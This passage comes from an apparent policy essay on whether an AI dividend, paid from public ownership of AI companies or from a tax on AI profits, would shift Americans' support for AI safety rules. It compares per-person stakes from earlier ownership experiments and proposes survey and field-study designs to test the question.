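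People may care more about the money than about ownership. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that most Democrats (75%), Republicans (62%) and independents (57%) supported a direct financial benefit. Almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. Only the youngest respondents preferred options such as public ownership, retraining and investment in AI safety.

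None of these published results shows whether a dividend would change support for regulating or slowing down AI. Someone who wants half of the companies' shares may want the money, a way to control the companies, or both. Answers about a fund that doesn't exist also can't show how people would feel after ten years of payments.

### How an AI dividend compares with the stakes in these studies

The table compares the amounts at stake. The AI figures use the earlier estimates, with 340 million US residents and a 5% yearly payout from the funds.

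| Study or proposal | Value of assets per person | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starbucks experiment | $20 | None |
| Israeli experiment | $50 or $100 | None |
| English experiment | About $70 | None |
| Swiss nuclear waste offer | None | $2,175 to $8,700 |
| Alaska's fund, 2025 | Over $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% levy on AI sales | None | About $25 |
| Public fund with 5% of AI companies | $2,100 | $103 |
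| Sanders's fund, with 50% | $20,600 | $1,029 |

Each resident's stake in Sanders's fund would be worth 200 to 400 times as much as each participant's assets in the Israeli experiment. If a new safety rule lowered AI companies' value by 10%, each resident would lose about $2,060 on paper and $103 a year in dividends. The same fall in prices would have cost an Israeli participant $5 or $10. Jha and Shayo found that self-interest didn't drive votes with stakes that small, but they point out that it might with much larger ones.

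The effect of a small stake can't be scaled up in proportion to estimate the effect of a larger one. In Israel, doubling the stake barely increased the effect. If $50 moved 6 people in 100 to the left, then at the same rate $1,000 would move 120 in 100, which is impossible.

A dividend also wouldn't require people to follow prices and make a decision every week, which seems to be what changed participants' minds in the experiments. Residents would receive one payment a year from a fund that somebody else managed, and many might learn nothing about AI companies from it. Those who did start to follow the companies might become more enthusiastic about AI's economic benefits, but they might also notice that a lawsuit or a serious accident had reduced their dividend.

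Self-interest would lead some people to support the restriction and others to oppose it. In the earlier model, if Americans owned half of the company equally and bore all of the harm, anyone who suffered less than a quarter of the average harm would gain from opposing the restriction. For something like face recognition, where a few people suffer most of the harm, a large majority could be in that position.

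To test this directly, researchers could survey two random groups about the same AI safety rule and tell only one group that everyone receives a $1,000 AI dividend, which the rule would cut by $100. To reliably detect a 5-point difference in support, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, for a total nearly twice the size of Verasight's survey. A better but more expensive study would pay people real dividends linked to AI companies' share prices for a year, and pay a control group the same amount from an unrelated source. That would separate the effect of owning part of AI from the effect of having more money.
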